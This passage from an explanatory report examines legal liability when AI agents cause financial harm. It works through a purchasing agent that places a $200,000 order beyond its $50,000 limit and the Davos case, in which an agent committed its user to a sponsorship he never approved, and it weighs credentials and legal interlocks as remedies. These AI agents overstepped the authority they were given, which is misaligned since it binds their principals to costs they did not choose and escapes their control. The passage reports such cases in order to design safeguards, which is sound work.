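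Gabison and Xian also argue that if only the orchestrator's developer is liable, the companies behind the other agents have no incentive to improve them. The developer could use its contracts to recover the loss from those companies, but only if it knew whose agent was at fault.

Logs may not be enough to settle that. *AUDITA* (2026) cites a benchmark on finding the cause of failures in multi-agent systems. The best methods that used a model as the judge identified the responsible agent in only 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Newer models may do better. The valve order is also an easier case than most, because a log containing the word "approved" and the provider's definition of it would be enough to answer the main question. In a chain of fifty agents that revised one another's work, the experts might still disagree even with a complete log.

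Gabison and Xian note that courts turn to joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes of a harm. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed a model bill that would authorize such liability along the supply chain of the most advanced AI models. The bill would treat these models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model.

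This would spare an injured person from working out each company's share, though a large model developer might pay for a small deployer's carelessness. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud and the agent harms another company. The model's developer may never have dealt with either business. The bill would probably help little with the valve order, which caused only a financial loss.

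*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a structure borrowed from company law, which holds a firm liable as a group instead of tracing each employee's contribution. A firm has assets and owners from which damages can be collected, but a group of agents that came together for one valve order has neither, so legislators would also have to require insurance or a common fund.

The policy group interface would classify AI agents by how autonomous they are. It draws an analogy with British law on automated vehicles, which shifts responsibility from drivers to vehicle manufacturers and software developers. The argument for shifting responsibility is strongest when the user has no effective control. The manufacturer had more control than a passenger, because it could have capped its orders.

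### The Davos sponsorship

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes deciding responsibility from the recorded interaction between a user and an AI agent. In one of his cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

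Yao proposes that courts ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Had the human set a goal?
- Do the logs connect that goal to the step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal that he had never approved. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and lets the contractor choose the methods. Yao would consider holding the developer, tool provider or deployer liable if the agent could commit large sums without a spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend. A court could draw conclusions against the company in charge of the logs if it had failed to keep them.

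The comparison with contractors fits contracts less well than torts. A client usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's torts, but a contractor with authority to make deals can still bind the client to a contract, as the sourcing firm does when it buys valves in the manufacturer's name. So Yao's approach doesn't settle whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship money. It is better suited to deciding whether he could recover the money from the company that built his agent.

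Under Yao's four questions, the manufacturer would be responsible for the valve order if it built the purchasing agent itself. The order served the manufacturer's goal of buying parts, exceeded the agent's permission and went out without confirmation, and the manufacturer had left out the cap. If a vendor had sold the manufacturer an agent with no way to set a cap, the manufacturer would have a much stronger claim against the vendor.

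### Making the seller check a credential

South and colleagues describe delegation credentials as the digital equivalent of a security procedure agreed on by both parties. Legislators could go further by requiring a credential for large orders and placing the risk on anyone who acts without checking it, somewhat as wire transfer rules do for banks.

Such a rule could change who can avoid the loss most cheaply. If a $1 automatic check replaced the seller's $500 phone call, the seller could avoid the loss for less than the manufacturer, whose review costs $200. The seller should then bear the loss if it accepts a $200,000 order from an agent whose credential allows only $50,000. The manufacturer would have to issue the credential and disclose its limit.

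The same rule would apply to the message from the forecasting agent. The provider had no credential that let it approve the manufacturer's spending, so the manufacturer acted on the word "approved" at its own risk. Both the manufacturer and the seller would then have acted without checking, and a statute would have to determine which of them bears the loss. Rasmusen finds cases in which the last party able to prevent a mistake bears the loss. Here that would be the seller, because it could still have stopped the order after the manufacturer's software made its mistake.

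An agent whose credential shows it has permission to order may still use poor judgment, so an order within the limit could cost the manufacturer $12,000. The manufacturer is best placed to prevent that loss because it knows how many valves it needs.

Smaller businesses could have more trouble with a mandatory rule. If a workshop can't issue credentials, sellers may refuse even its sensible orders. Requiring credentials only for orders above perhaps $10,000 would protect many of these businesses and still cover the valve order.

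### A legal check before each act

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose the most elaborate system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Their opening example involves Alice, a bank's payments agent, and Bob, the treasury agent of one of the bank's corporate customers. Today, Alice and Bob can use access keys to exchange payment instructions, but the limits on their authority are set out in contracts and policies that neither agent can read during the exchange. Under the proposed system, both companies' software would check those documents before a payment.

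Applied to the valve order, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer registers its purchasing agent in an independent public registry, which links the agent to the company responsible for it.
2. It attaches a mandate that states the $50,000 limit in ordinary language and in code.
3. Before the agent can send an order, a separate program called a legal interlock compares the order with the mandate. The interlock can allow the order, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to another system that has the missing information.
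4. The agent presents a signed record of its authority to the seller, whose own interlock also checks the order.
5. Both companies keep a record of the decision.

The interlock would refer the $200,000 order to a person, because it doesn't automatically reject everything outside an agent's mandate. If the manufacturer and the seller had put the $50,000 limit in their contract, the interlock would reject the order. The forecasting agent's "approved" wouldn't change either result. Blycha and colleagues build on an Australian report that warns against treating an upstream agent's output as proof of authorization. The interlock would instead check whether the purchasing agent actually had permission.

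Ordinary security software doesn't necessarily enforce an AI agent's spending limit. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, confines each agent to an isolated environment and controls which outside systems it can contact. Blycha and colleagues point out that an order over the spending limit goes to an approved supplier through the same permitted connection as an order under it. Software that checks only the connection would let both through.

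Turning legal language into code is a bigger difficulty. Blycha and colleagues would let a contract pair a broad promise with a precise coded instruction that doesn't have to mean the same thing. In their example, the contract requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", and the code makes it call home five times a day to ask how many movie tickets to buy. If nobody answers, it buys none. This avoids defining "good" in code, but an agent could follow the instruction exactly and still behave badly. The contract can also have a person or a model judge the agent's conduct against the promise. Blycha and colleagues admit that poor drafting could cause more harm than it prevents.

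The system also depends on other companies using it. Blycha and colleagues suggest that businesses refuse to deal with unregistered AI agents. This would encourage registration, but early adopters could lose some customers. A person who receives a referred order may also approve it without reading it. The paper doesn't settle whether a credential that overstates an agent's permission could create apparent authority. A seller would need to know this if the credential gave the purchasing director's $50,000 limit as 50,000 valves.

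Blycha and colleagues are still running simulations to measure how much harm their system prevents, so its benefits are uncertain. The $200 cap would provide most of the protection for the valve order alone. The larger system is easier to justify when AI agents trade with unfamiliar companies, because a seller can't tell whether a new buyer has installed a cap.
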